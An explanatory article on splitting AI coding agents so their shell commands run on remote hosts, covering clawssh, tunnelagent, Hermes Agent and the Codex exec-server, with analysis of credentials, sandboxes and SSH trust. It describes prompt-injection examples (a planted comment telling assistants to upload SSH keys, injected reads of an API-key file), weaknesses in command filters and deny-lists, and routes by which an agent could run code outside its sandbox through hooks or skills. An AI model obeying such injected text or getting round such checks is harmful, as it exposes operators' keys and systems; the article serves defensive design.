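# Running an AI agent's shell commands on a separate machine

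## The parts of an agent and where each can run

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out. A coding agent, for example, reads a repository, runs its tests and edits its files. It does this mostly through shell commands, the text instructions that people type into a terminal. In the simplest setup, these commands run on the same computer as the agent. In a growing number of systems, the agent sends them over a network to another machine, which may belong to someone else.

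Vendors use different names for the parts of an agent. The model is the language model, which reads the conversation and proposes the next action. The harness is the program that calls the model, passes on its requests and returns the results. Some vendors call it the "engine" or "brain". *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" more broadly, for the whole runtime layer that supplies an agent's control logic, constraints and monitoring. A tool call is a structured request from the model, such as a request to run a shell command or read a file. The executor is the program that receives and runs the command, and the execution host is the machine, virtual machine or container where the command runs.

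### One question, two commands

Suppose a programmer opens an agent in a project folder and types "why does this test fail?" The harness first builds a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what this prompt contains in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: general instructions, a description of each tool, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the working directory, the name of the user's shell, and finally the question.

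The harness sends all this to the model, which replies with a call to the `shell` tool containing the command `pytest tests/test_invoice.py`. The command has not run yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness passes the command to the executor, which starts the process and collects its output, here an error report ending with the message that 118.99 does not equal 119.00.

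Next, the harness adds the call and its output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model replies with a second call, `cat src/invoice.py`, which prints the source file. The harness adds that call and its output too, then sends a third request. This time the reply contains no tool call, only a message telling the programmer that the function rounds every line of the invoice before adding them up, and should round once at the end. Since there is no call to run, the harness shows the message and stops.

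So two commands took three requests to the model, and the last request carried the question, the error report and the source file. Codex resends the history with every request until the conversation passes a length limit, then sends a shorter replacement. Anthropic's interface is also stateless, according to its developer documentation, *Bash tool*. The shell's state stays on the execution host. If the executor keeps one shell process alive, a change of directory in one command still holds in the next, but the model receives only that process's output.

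Very little passes between the harness and the executor. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, they are linked by a single function, `execute(name, input) → string`. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that the harness has no information about whether the other end is a container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator. This narrow interface makes the executor easy to move to another machine. It also means that whatever the agent learns about the execution host arrives as text from that host.

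The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. The host administrator has full control of the execution host and may be someone else, such as a university computing centre or a client. The inference credential is the key or token used to authorise and pay for calls to the model. A separate execution credential lets a harness and an executor connect to each other. Over SSH, the standard protocol for reaching a remote machine's command line, this is usually the user's private key. An approval is permission, given by a person or through a rule, to run one proposed command.

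### What "local" can mean

OpenAI describes the command-line version of Codex as a local software agent. Its harness and commands run on the user's computer, but the model normally doesn't. Codex sends prompts to a web address, which the user can change in a configuration file. "Local" could therefore refer to where the model runs, where the harness runs, or where the commands run.

Where the weights run is largely a configuration choice. Anthropic's *Overview* of Claude Desktop on third-party providers lists Google Cloud, Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry, a gateway run by the operator, and Anthropic as places the app can send its model calls. PrivateGPT's *Claude Desktop* guide explains how to connect the app to a self-hosted model server. The weights can therefore move from a provider's data centre to a machine in the same building while the rest of the agent stays where it is, so "local"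 is least confusing when it refers to the machine where the harness runs.

An agent's tools can run in different places within one conversation. Anthropic's shell and file-editing tools run in the developer's application, whereas its web search and code-execution tools run on Anthropic's own servers, normally before the developer's program sees any result. Tools can also have different restrictions. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, and add-on tools have to enforce their own limits. An agent described as running in a sandbox may therefore run shell commands such as `cat` inside it but use a database tool that the sandbox doesn't cover.

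Existing systems place these parts differently. clawssh and Hermes Agent keep the harness with the operator and run its tools over SSH. Anthropic's *SSH remote sessions* describes how Claude Desktop can run the whole harness on the remote machine, leaving only the interface on the user's device. With Managed Agents, the harness runs at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), customers can run the commands in Anthropic's containers or on their own infrastructure.

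| Placement | Weights (administrator) | Harness (administrator) | Commands (administrator) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One computer, e.g. Codex on a laptop | Provider's servers (provider) or own server (operator) | User's computer (operator) | Same computer (operator) |
| Tools sent over SSH, e.g. clawssh, Hermes Agent | Provider's servers (provider) or own server (operator) | Operator's machine (operator) | Remote host (host administrator, perhaps a third party) |
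| Harness on the remote host, e.g. Claude Desktop over SSH | Configured provider (provider) or own server (operator) | Remote host (host administrator) | Same remote host (host administrator) |
| Everything at the vendor, e.g. Managed Agents by default | Anthropic | Anthropic | Containers at Anthropic (Anthropic) |
| Harness at the vendor, commands at the customer, e.g. Managed Agents with self-hosted sandboxes | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer's infrastructure (customer) |

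The last column is a simplification. On a rented virtual machine, the customer has the root account, but the cloud company still controls the hardware it runs on.

### One file, three placements

Suppose a remote host holds `customers.csv`, a list of a firm's customers and their addresses, and an agent runs `cat customers.csv` there. The command is the same wherever the agent's other parts run, but their location affects who can see the rows.

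If the weights and the harness both run on the operator's machine, the executor reads the file and sends its contents over the encrypted connection to the harness, which puts them into a prompt for the model. The operator sees the data, and so can the host administrator, who already had access. No outside company receives it. But the data has still left the host, so if a rule requires customer data to stay on that server, the operator has broken it without using any cloud service.

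When a provider hosts the weights, the first steps are the same, but the harness then sends the rows to the provider in the next prompt and in each later request while they remain in the conversation. Encrypting the SSH link doesn't prevent this, because the harness decrypts the data before sending it on. A sandbox around `cat` doesn't help either if the agent may read the file. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the sandboxes of both Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Codex control what the agent can do, but that the cloud model still receives the raw contents of files in the permitted folders.

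Developers can reduce how much data reaches the model. Running `head -1 customers.csv` would give it just the column names, which are often enough for it to write a script that processes the rest on the host. Anthropic advises developers to redact credentials and other secrets from output before returning it to the model. Yu and colleagues object that redaction filters miss secrets specific to a field or company, and that running the model on one's own hardware gives up the planning ability of the strongest cloud models. They propose sending the cloud model an abstract description of the files instead. In their own tests on 60 tasks, this method disclosed none of the sensitive items and reduced usefulness by less than 2.2%. It would presumably do worse on tasks that depend on the exact wording of a file.

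In the remaining placement, the harness runs on the remote host, next to the file, and the weights are at a provider. The harness now sends the rows from the host to the provider, and the output also streams back to the operator's screen. The provider sees exactly what it saw before, so moving the harness closer to the data doesn't keep the data from whoever runs the weights. The host administrator, however, gains access to the session transcript, including the operator's questions and the model's answers, and to the inference credential, because both are on the host. Anthropic leaves the feature off in third-party deployments until an administrator lists the permitted hosts, because the feature sends that credential to them. Docker's *Connect Claude Desktop to a sandbox* warns that the same arrangement reduces isolation even when the remote machine is the user's own sandbox.

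### Why people split agents

One reason to run commands on a separate machine is that the code cannot, or should not, leave a server. Anthropic presents SSH sessions as a way to work on a development server or build machine without copying the code to the user's device. The repository as a whole stays on the server, but any file the model reads is still sent to the machine running the model. Private networks raise a related problem because the first version of Managed Agents assumed that everything the agent worked on was in the same container as the harness. Customers with private networks therefore had to connect them to Anthropic's network or run the harness themselves. Self-hosted sandboxes keep the commands and files inside the customer's network.

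Some jobs run on a separate machine because they need special hardware. Claude Science, an Anthropic research application, can send jobs over SSH to a workstation with a graphics processor or to a computing cluster, without installing anything on the host, according to Anthropic's *Remote compute clusters*. When the user adds a host, the application records its processors, memory and job scheduler. Before a remote job runs, the application shows the command and script on a card, and the user can approve it once, for the conversation, for the project or globally. The job then runs outside any sandbox and can read and write anything the user's account can on that machine.

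Disposable environments matter more to people who run many agents. In the early Managed Agents design, one container held the harness, the session log and the workspace, so the session was lost if the container failed. Anthropic's engineers could hardly debug a stuck container because it often held user data. After they moved the harness out of the container, it received a container failure as a failed tool call and could start a replacement from a standard recipe. Sessions could also begin before any container existed, and Anthropic reports that the median wait for the model's first output fell by roughly 60%.

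In the same redesign, Anthropic stored the tokens outside the sandbox to keep them away from code that the model generates. Previously that code ran in the container that held the tokens, so an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment, which takes one short command. Splitting an agent doesn't guarantee this separation. Claude Desktop's SSH sessions also split the agent, but they send the inference credential to the machine that runs the commands.

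### SSH, sandboxes and prompt injection

SSH authenticates in both directions. The client uses the server's host key to verify that it has reached the right machine. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) explains that the client must know the public half of this key in advance, either from its own list of hosts or through a certification authority. On a first connection the client may have neither, and a user who accepts the key without checking it could be talking to an impostor that relays the traffic. The user usually proves possession of a private key. The client signs data that includes the user name and a unique session identifier, and the server checks the signature and whether it accepts that key for that user. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Authentication Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) gives the exact message. Neither check covers what software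 the server runs or whether its output is true, so a server under an intruder's control can still pass the host key check.

A sandbox limits which files, processes and networks a command can reach. It can be a set of operating-system rules around one process, a container, or a full virtual machine. Filtering the text of commands is much weaker. Anthropic's sample filter allows a short list of programs and rejects the pipe symbol that joins two commands, but `cat data.txt|grep x` gets through because the symbol has no spaces around it. Anthropic calls the filter a tripwire and recommends running the whole shell session in a container or virtual machine. Such a sandbox protects the rest of the host from the command, but it doesn't protect the agent from the host administrator, who controls the sandbox from outside.

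Prompt injection is text, placed in data the model reads, that gets the model to follow an attacker's instructions. It works because instructions and data reach the model in the same stream. For example, a comment in `src/invoice.py` might tell automated assistants to upload the user's SSH keys before fixing the test, and the model might then request a command that does so. The attacker needs access only to a file that the agent will open, not to the model or the harness. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic failure as the agent treating tool output as trusted instruction. How often prompt injection succeeds varies with the model and the attack. Even when the model has complied, a refused approval or a sandbox without network access can stop the upload.

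### Harm in two directions

The agent can damage the host. A mistaken or injected command may delete files, leak them or change settings, within the rights of the account it runs under. Anthropic tells administrators to review the SSH account's rights, including any permission to act as root, as they would for a person who runs commands there. Sandboxes and approvals mostly address this risk to the host.

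Whoever controls the host can also mislead or attack the agent. Ylonen and Lonvick write that if a server has been compromised, so are the sessions on it, and "There are no mitigating factors for this." They were writing about remote logins, and running an agent adds further risks. If the host returns `1 passed` for a failing test, the model may have no other evidence of the result. A hostile administrator can put injected instructions into the output of any command, without waiting for the agent to open a planted file, and can copy an inference credential if the harness runs on the host.

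Injected output can also affect machines other than the execution host. Under the same specification, SSH policy should not let a server run commands on the client's machine. If an agent has tools on both machines, however, the host can return text that leads the model to request a local command, which the harness then runs on the operator's computer.

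## Sending a local agent's tools over SSH: clawssh and Hermes Agent

Deno's *clawssh* is an open-source wrapper that starts Claude Code on the user's laptop with its usual interface, but runs its shell commands and file operations on a remote machine over SSH. The remote machine needs only an SSH server. The user's login, settings and session history stay on the laptop, so the remote machine never receives the inference credential. Anthropic warns that Claude Desktop's SSH sessions do send that credential to the remote machine.

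### How clawssh redirects Claude Code

clawssh runs Claude Code on Node.js, which executes JavaScript programs outside a browser. These programs reach the operating system through built-in modules. They use `fs` to read and write files and `child_process` to start other programs. Before launching Claude Code, clawssh sets an environment variable, `NODE_OPTIONS`, that makes Node.js load a file of clawssh's own first. That file replaces functions in the two modules. When Claude Code later calls what should be the ordinary function for reading a file, the replacement fetches the file from the remote host.

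Claude Code also uses these modules for internal tasks, such as reading its settings and saving the session history, and those calls have to stay on the laptop. The patch therefore has to separate the two kinds of call, and a mistake would read or write a file on the wrong machine. Deno lists four tools that reach the remote host: Bash, Read, Write and Edit. The list doesn't include hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) or add-on tool servers, so anyone who uses them should check where they run. Setting `CLAWSSH_DEBUG=1` helps by making clawssh log the tool calls it intercepts.

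This method also depends on Claude Code's internals, so a new release could break it. For OpenCode, another coding agent, clawssh installs a plugin that replaces the built-in tools with versions that use SSH, which should be less fragile.

### One read, one edit, one command

In an example from Deno's *Claude Code over SSH*, a user connects to a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, and tells the agent that the temperature readings are off. Claude Code reads `src/sensor.py` and finds a miscalculated offset on line 42. It changes the offset from +2.5°C to +0.3°C, then runs `python3 test_sensors.py`, and 8 tests pass. If the weights are at Anthropic, the data moves roughly like this:

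| Step | Laptop to Pi | Pi to laptop | Laptop to Anthropic, in the next request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read | Path of the file | Contents of the file | Contents of the file |
| Edit | New version of the file | Confirmation that the write succeeded | Short report of the change |
| Command | The command and its working directory | Output and exit code | Output |

For an edit, the model supplies only the passage to change and its replacement. Since clawssh redirects file calls rather than whole edits, Claude Code presumably makes the substitution on the laptop and sends the whole new file back.

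The Pi never receives the user's question, the model's explanations or the Claude login. Its administrator can still record every command and compare each file before and after, which is enough to reconstruct most of the work. Deno's promise that "Your credentials never leave your laptop" is accurate if it means they don't go to the Pi, but the Claude login does go to Anthropic. The promise doesn't cover credentials stored on the Pi, such as a database password in a settings file, which also go to Anthropic if the agent reads them.

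Deno also describes the agent loop as "sandboxed locally", which overstates its isolation. The loop stays off the Pi, but the harness runs on the laptop with the user's ordinary rights. Another advertised feature is starting a session on a Mac and resuming it on a second computer. Because clawssh keeps sessions in local files, the user has to copy them to the second computer first.

### Mounted folders and synchronised copies

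SmartAppsCo's *tunnelagent* (2026) gets a similar result without changing the agent's internals, so it also works with Codex and other agents. It uses a program called `sshfs` to make the remote folder appear as an ordinary folder on the operator's computer, so the agent's file tools can work on the remote files. According to Debian's *SSHFS*, `sshfs` relies on a kernel module called FUSE on the local side and on SFTP, SSH's own file-transfer service, on the remote side.

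Shell commands need a second mechanism. tunnelagent creates a link to itself named `bash` in a temporary folder on the system's search path for programs. When the agent runs `bash`, tunnelagent starts instead, changes the local paths in the command to remote ones, and runs the command over SSH. It also adds a note to the agent's system prompt explaining that the work is on a remote machine.

This works only if the agent calls `bash` by name. If the agent starts `/bin/bash` by its full path, or runs `python3` without a shell, the command runs on the operator's computer. This could be hard to notice because the remote files are in the mounted folder. A test might pass using the Python and libraries on the operator's computer instead of the server's.

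tunnelagent lets the user mark files as private with patterns such as `.env` or `*.key`. The mounted folder refuses access to them, the substitute shell blocks commands that mention them, and the system prompt tells the agent to stay away. SmartAppsCo argues that if one layer fails, the others catch the attempt. For shell commands, however, the first layer does nothing, because these run on the remote machine and never touch the mounted folder. What remains is a check on the text of the command and a request to the model. A script that lists a directory and opens every file in it doesn't have to mention `.env` at all.

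LangWatch's *claude-remote* instead keeps a full copy of the files on each machine, using a synchronisation program called Mutagen. Searching a large project through `sshfs` is slow because every operation crosses the network, whereas a synchronised copy is as fast as any local folder and still works when the connection drops. LangWatch lists disk space and sync delay as drawbacks, but says syncing is near-instant in practice.

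Even a short delay in syncing files can mislead an agent, because agents often run a test right after an edit. Suppose the agent corrects the rounding in its local copy of `src/invoice.py` and immediately runs the test on the server. If the command arrives before the new file, the test runs on the old version and fails again. The model may conclude that its fix was wrong and replace correct code with something worse. Similarly, if a command on the server rewrites a file, for example to format it, the agent may edit its outdated local copy before the change arrives.

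The solution is to make each command wait until synchronisation has finished. Mutagen has a `flush` command for this. App Mesh's *AI coding agent remote sandbox* describes a tool for Codex and Claude Code that packs and uploads the files itself, then runs the command on a server through App Mesh's own interface instead of SSH. If the upload always finishes first, the server can't test an old version, though files that the command changes still have to be copied back. Both methods leave the code on both machines, so synchronisation is no use to someone who split the agent because the code must stay on the server.

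In the remote mode of the code editor Zed, the interface runs on the user's computer and calls the language model from there, while the source files, terminal and code analysis programs are on the remote machine. This avoids a second copy of the files that could fall out of date, and it needs no disguised shell. But unlike clawssh and tunnelagent, Zed has to install its own server program on the remote machine.

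### Hermes Agent's SSH backend

Hermes Agent is an open-source personal agent that can run for months, take requests through Telegram or Slack, and carry out scheduled jobs. It has remote execution built in. The user chooses where commands run, which Hermes calls the "backend". This can be the same machine, a container, a cloud sandbox or an SSH host. Nous Research's *Terminal environment plugin* specifies that a backend must accept a command and return its output and exit code.

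According to *Terminal backends*, Hermes keeps one SSH connection open so that later commands start quickly, and it preserves the remote shell's state between calls. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* explains that the file tools `read_file`, `write_file` and `patch` are built on the shell interface, so reading a file becomes a command on the SSH host. Hermes therefore doesn't need a separate file-access mechanism that must be kept on the same machine as the shell.

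Hermes checks commands before they leave the operator's machine. Nous Research's *Security* lists patterns that trigger a check, including recursive deletion, stopping a system service and piping a downloaded script into a shell. By default, an auxiliary language model reviews flagged commands, approving low-risk ones, refusing clearly dangerous ones and passing doubtful ones to the user, who has five minutes to answer before Hermes refuses. Hermes applies these checks to SSH, where the remote machine may be a production server, but skips them for containers and cloud sandboxes, on the grounds that destructive commands inside them can't harm the host.

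The check has two gaps on a remote host. It examines the text of a command such as `./deploy.sh` but not the contents of the script, which are on the other machine. If the user answers "always", Hermes saves a pattern such as `systemctl` without a host name and silently approves matching commands in all future sessions. A user who approves service restarts this way on a test server has also approved them on the production server if they later point Hermes at it.

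### Testing the README's claim

An older version of Nous Research's introductory README, *Hermes Agent*, recommends sending the agent's commands to a separate machine to stop the agent from changing its own code or reading private API keys. A later feature table in Nous Research's *Tools & Toolsets* still describes SSH as a way to keep the agent away from its own code.

For the shell and file tools, the claim is true. Hermes keeps its API keys in `~/.hermes/.env`. If an injected instruction in a web page leads the model to run `cat ~/.hermes/.env`, the command runs on the SSH host, where that file normally doesn't exist. The SSH backend also keeps these tools from adding code to Hermes. When its messaging gateway starts, Hermes loads every valid hook in `~/.hermes/hooks/` without asking, and that folder is not on its list of protected paths. An agent using the local backend could write a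 hook there for Hermes to run at the next start, but with the SSH backend, `write_file` would put the hook on the SSH host, where Hermes wouldn't load it.

Hermes has other tools, though, and the security policy describes most of them as outside the backend's reach:

| Part of Hermes | Where it runs with the SSH backend |
| --- | --- |
| Shell commands (`terminal`) | SSH host |
| File tools (`read_file`, `write_file`, `patch`) | SSH host |
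| Python scripts (`execute_code`) | Agent's machine according to the security policy, SSH host according to the tool's documentation |
| MCP servers that Hermes starts | Agent's machine |
| Plugins, hooks and Python code in skills | Agent's machine, inside the Hermes process |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting extra tools to an agent. Hermes starts an MCP server as a separate process on the operator's machine. It removes API keys from the process's environment variables, but the process can still open files on that machine. If the operator has installed an MCP server for browsing the home folder, the injected instruction that failed through the shell could succeed through this server, because it can read `~/.hermes/.env` from the operator's disk.

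Plugins and hooks run inside the Hermes process and can read whatever Hermes has in memory, including its credentials. Skills are stored instructions, sometimes with Python code, that Hermes loads when a task needs them. Nous Research warns that skills execute arbitrary Python when Hermes imports them. According to the README, the agent also writes new skills for itself. If a skill written by the agent can include Python, the agent can run code on the local machine without using the shell.

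The documentation is inconsistent about where `execute_code`, a tool for running Python scripts that call several other tools, runs those scripts. According to the security policy, they run in a process on the agent's machine. Nous Research's *Code Execution (Programmatic Tool Calling)* begins with the same description, but later says that SSH backends run the scripts in a remote Python process, which requires Python 3 on the remote machine. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Configuration* likewise says that the Docker backend runs `execute_code` inside the container. The policy may be out of date on this point. An operator can check an installed version by asking Hermes to run an `execute_code` script that prints the machine's name.

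Where the script runs matters because a script on the agent's machine could open the key file directly. Hermes strips keys from the script's environment but passes along the location of the Hermes folder, and in a session at the user's own computer, the script's file operations normally need no approval. If the script runs on the SSH host instead, it can still call tools through Hermes, up to 50 times per run by default. It can use seven tools, which include web search but no MCP tools.

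The README's claim therefore holds for an agent that has only shell and file tools. Nous Research now says much the same in its policy, which describes an operator who expects a terminal backend to contain anything outside the shell as "operating outside the supported security posture". For agents that read web pages, email or messages from strangers, Nous Research recommends putting the entire Hermes process inside a container or a stricter sandbox. Nawi reads the policy the same way in *Running Hermes Agent in the Cloud Safely* and argues that most cloud deployments fall into this category. Nawi also promotes a command-checking product in the article, but this advice doesn't depend on it.

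Even for shell commands, using a remote machine protects the keys only if it doesn't share files with the machine running Hermes. University clusters often give users the same home folder on every computer. If Hermes runs on one computer and sends commands to another, `cat ~/.hermes/.env` still prints the keys.

Credentials can also reach the remote machine through environment variables. Hermes sends none over SSH by default. A variable reaches the remote shell only if the operator or a skill declares it and the host's SSH server is set to accept it, and Hermes blocks forwarding of its own provider keys. Wiz's *GHSA-j9pv-rrcj-6pfx* reports that the SSH backend of OpenClaw, another open-source agent, passed its complete environment to the local `ssh` program. The maintainers rated the flaw low severity because the variables reached the remote host only if someone had turned on forwarding,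 and they fixed it in version 2026.3.31.

### Hermes with a locally run model

Hermes can also use a model on the operator's own hardware, so the model and the harness both run locally and only the commands run elsewhere. Nous Research supports connecting Hermes to a self-hosted model server. According to Crosley, since version 0.22.0 Hermes can also manage a local runtime itself using llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers.

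If such an agent runs `tail -100 /var/log/mail.log` on the SSH host, Hermes also keeps the hundred lines in the session database on the operator's disk. As with `customers.csv` earlier, no model provider sees them as long as every model Hermes uses is local.

In the older README, Nous Research notes that image analysis, web summaries and a feature that combines several models go through OpenRouter, an online service that passes requests to many models, even when the main model is self-hosted. If the auxiliary model that judges dangerous commands runs at a provider, that provider also receives the text of each command Hermes asks the model to judge, and a command can contain a customer's name or a password.

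If a user talks to Hermes through a chat service such as Telegram, that service also receives the agent's answers and the details of any dangerous command Hermes asks the user to approve. To keep the mail log on the two machines, the user has to work in the terminal and point the auxiliary models at local servers.

Running the model locally changes who can read the output, but it doesn't limit what a command can do. The command `rm -r /srv/mail` deletes the same files whether a local or a hosted model issues it.

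### The SSH account as the limit of damage

The host runs each command it receives over SSH under the account that logged in, and the host's operating system enforces that account's permissions. This limit applies to clawssh, tunnelagent and Hermes, even if the model has followed an injected instruction. If the account is `invoice-agent` and it may write only to `/srv/invoices`, a mistaken command can ruin the invoices but not the web server's configuration.

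One of Deno's examples lacks this protection because it logs in as `root` to a container that serves a web interface. The agent finds a wrong database address and fixes it by editing the program's configuration, but it could have used the same login to delete every file in the container. A separate account with its own key takes a few minutes to set up, and the administrator can later revoke it without locking out the user. Nous Research's example settings have moved toward a separate key. The older README used `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, typically a person's general-purpose key, while the current security page uses one called `hermes_agent_key`.

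`sudo`, which lets an ordinary account run commands as root, can undo the limit. Hermes lets the user store a sudo password in its settings or enter it once per session. `sudo` runs on the SSH host, so Hermes has to send the password there, and a hostile administrator could record it. Once Hermes has the password, later commands in the session can also run as root.

A narrow rule on the host is safer. It could let `invoice-agent` run only `systemctl restart invoices` as root, without a password. The rule needs careful wording because some programs can start others. For example, an account that may run a text editor as root can usually open a root shell from inside the editor.

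The account can also give the agent access to systems beyond the host. If `/srv/invoices` contains the password for a payment service, the agent can use that service. An administrator who sets up the account should check which files it can change, which credentials it can read, and which other machines it can contact.

### Forwarded keys

An SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents) is a small program that holds a user's unlocked private keys and signs logins with them. Normally it serves only programs on the user's own computer. If the user turns on agent forwarding, SSH creates a socket (a connection point for programs) on the remote host and passes signing requests from there back to the user's computer. The user can then log in to another server from the remote host, or push code to GitHub, without storing a key on that host.

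File permissions keep other ordinary users of the host away from the socket, but root can bypass them. OpenSSH's manual warns that anyone who can bypass them can't copy the keys but can use them to authenticate as the user. This access lasts as long as the connection. tunnelagent and Hermes both keep a connection open between commands, so with forwarding turned on, the keys would remain usable while the AI agent was idle.

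The AI agent can also use the forwarded keys, because its commands run under the account that owns the socket. If the agent ran `ssh backup-server` on the host, it would log in with the user's identity, even if nobody intended it to reach the backup server. Restricting the agent's account on the host therefore does little to limit the damage it can do on other machines that accept those keys.

clawssh passes SSH options through, and a user may have switched on forwarding in a configuration file years ago, so it is worth checking before the first session. People who use forwarding only to get through an intermediate server can use SSH's `-J` option instead, which clawssh supports. The laptop then logs in to the final host itself, and the intermediate server merely relays encrypted traffic. Where forwarding is unavoidable, the user can load keys with `ssh-add -c`, which asks for confirmation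 each time a program wants a signature.

### Deny-lists and file permissions

Hermes has a list of files that its file tools may not write, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. Nous Research acknowledges that the list does not fully protect these files. It applies to `write_file` and `patch`, but the terminal tool runs as the same user and can overwrite them with a shell command. Nous Research's *Secure Hermes on a work machine* therefore recommends moving commands off the machine as the strongest isolation.

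Hermes also lets users forbid commands by pattern. A rule against `git push --force*` catches simple disguises such as `git pu""sh --force`, because Hermes cleans up the text before comparing it. It doesn't catch a script that runs the same command, or a renamed copy of `git`. These rules are useful for preventing accidents and for signalling to a cooperative model that it should stop, but they fail when a forbidden command is written in a way Hermes doesn't recognise.

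File permissions on the host don't have this weakness. If root owns `/etc/invoices/prod.key` and only root may read it, the operating system denies `invoice-agent` access whether the request comes from `cat`, a Python script or the file-transfer service behind `sshfs`. The client doesn't have to detect the attempt, and a bug in clawssh or Hermes can't grant access. The agent could still get the key through a careless `sudo` rule, or through another program on the host that reads the key and reveals it to any user who requests it.

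## A protocol for remote commands: the Codex exec-server

SSH carries a command to the remote host as text and brings back whatever the command prints, so clawssh, tunnelagent and Hermes Agent each had to add their own way of handling files. OpenAI instead designed a protocol with a separate message for each operation. Its exec-server uses this protocol to start processes and handle files for the Codex harness. According to *The codex exec-server Subcommand*, the exec-server has been part of the Codex code since version 0.117.0, in March 2026.

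The harness stays on the operator's machine, and the weights usually run at OpenAI. Inside the harness, one interface covers both local and remote commands, so the rest of the program doesn't change when the commands move to a server. (Codex can also run its whole harness on a remote host, which carries different risks.)

### Opening a connection

The harness and the exec-server exchange JSON-RPC messages over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that either side can send at any time. JSON-RPC is a convention for calling functions in another program. A request has a number, a method name and parameters, and the response repeats the number. A notification has no number and needs no response.

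OpenAI's README for the program, *codex-exec-server*, describes the handshake. The harness sends `initialize` with its name, waits for an empty response, and sends an `initialized` notification. It can then start processes and work with files.

This handshake contains no password or token. In March 2026, OpenAI's developers listed authentication at this step as work to do before the connection could serve as a trust boundary, and the later README still describes none for direct connections. *The codex exec-server Subcommand* claims that tokens protect remote exec-servers, but it cites the documentation of a different Codex program, the app-server. Connections to `ws://` addresses are also unencrypted. Without authentication, anyone who can reach the exec-server's port may be able to run commands as the account that started it. An administrator can avoid this by making the exec-server accept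 only local connections and reaching it through an SSH tunnel.

In its remote mode, the exec-server registers with an OpenAI service and connects outward to a relay that links it to the harness. *Codex CLI v0.141.0* (2026) describes how the two ends now encrypt this traffic with Noise, a framework for setting up secure channels without certificates. The exec-server proves its identity with a key registered in advance. The article calls the authentication mutual, but the harness uses a new key for each session, so that key alone can't show who the harness belongs to, and the login to the service has to establish it.

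### Starting a process and reading its output

To run the test from the earlier example on a server, the harness might send this request:

```json
{"id": 7, "method": "process/start", "params": {
  "processId": "test-1",
  "argv": ["bash", "-lc", "pytest tests/test_invoice.py"],
  "cwd": "/srv/invoices",
  "env": {"PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin"},
  "tty": false, "pipeStdin": false, "arg0": null}}
```

The harness chooses the `processId` and uses it in later messages about the same process. `argv` lists the program and its arguments separately, so a space inside an argument can't split it in two. Here the program is a shell, which still interprets the third item as a command line. `cwd` is the working directory and must be an absolute path. `env` holds the environment variables.

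If `tty` is true, the executor gives the process a simulated terminal. Many programs behave differently in a terminal, for example by showing a progress bar or asking for confirmation. The harness can send input to a process that has a terminal, or to one without a terminal if it set `pipeStdin` when starting the process. `arg0` changes the name the program starts under, which ordinary commands rarely need.

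The response to `process/start` only repeats the `processId`. Output follows in numbered chunks, each labelled as normal output, error output or terminal output. JSON can carry only text, and a program may print bytes that aren't valid text, so the chunks are in base64, which represents any bytes as letters, digits and a few symbols. This makes the data about a third longer.

When the process ends, the executor sends `process/exited` with the exit code and the next number in the same sequence. A harness that has received output 1 and an exit numbered 3 can detect that message 2 is missing and call `process/read` for everything after number 1, with limits on the size of the reply and how long to wait. However, the executor doesn't keep output forever. OpenAI's March notes mention a warning for when it discards some, so a very long build log could have a gap that the harness can detect but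 can't fill.

The README includes a small session in which a shell program prints `ready` and then repeats each line it receives with `echo:` in front:

| Sender | Message | Main content | Decoded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harness | `initialize` | `example-client` | |
| Executor | Response | Empty | |
| Harness | `initialized` | | |
| Harness | `process/start` | `proc-1`, the shell program, folder `/tmp` | |
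| Executor | Response | `proc-1` | |
| Executor | `process/output`, number 1 | `cmVhZHkK` | `ready` and a line break |
| Harness | `process/write` | `aGVsbG8K` | `hello` and a line break |
| Executor | Response | `accepted` | |
| Executor | `process/output`, number 2 | `ZWNobzpoZWxsbwo=` | `echo:hello` and a line break |
| Harness | `process/terminate` | `proc-1` | |
| Executor | Response | `running: true` | |
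| Executor | `process/exited`, number 3 | Exit code 0 | |
| Executor | `process/closed` | `proc-1` | |

The response `accepted` means the executor has taken the bytes, not that the program has acted on them. `running: true` means there was still a process to stop. The example slightly simplifies a real session. It requests a terminal but labels the output as ordinary output, and it omits the typed `hello` that a real terminal would normally also show.

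The numbers reveal lost output but not false output, because a host administrator can number an invented `1 passed` correctly too.

### File operations and their sandbox

The exec-server can read, write, copy and remove files, create and list directories, and report a file's metadata. All paths are absolute. A file request can include a `sandbox` object with a policy, such as allowing only reads or allowing writes only within the workspace. The exec-server then carries out the operation in a separate helper process under those restrictions.

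The policy is optional, and the harness supplies it. It can stop a mistaken edit that the model requests through a working harness, but not someone who has taken over the connection and leaves the policy out. *The codex exec-server Subcommand* therefore overstates the protection when it says a client can't get around the restrictions by changing its messages. In the README, `process/start` has no sandbox field, so the harness presumably starts a sandbox program that runs the command. As with SSH, the account or container in which the executor runs has to set the outer limit.

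### Variables from the wrong machine

Environment variables are named values that every process receives when it starts, such as `HOME`, the user's home folder, and `PATH`, the list of folders to search for programs. Until April 2026, Codex assembled these values on the harness's machine even when the command ran on another one. According to pull request 17216 in OpenAI's *codex-exec-server* (2026), the harness forwarded the whole set, so remote processes could inherit `HOME` and `PATH` from the harness's machine.

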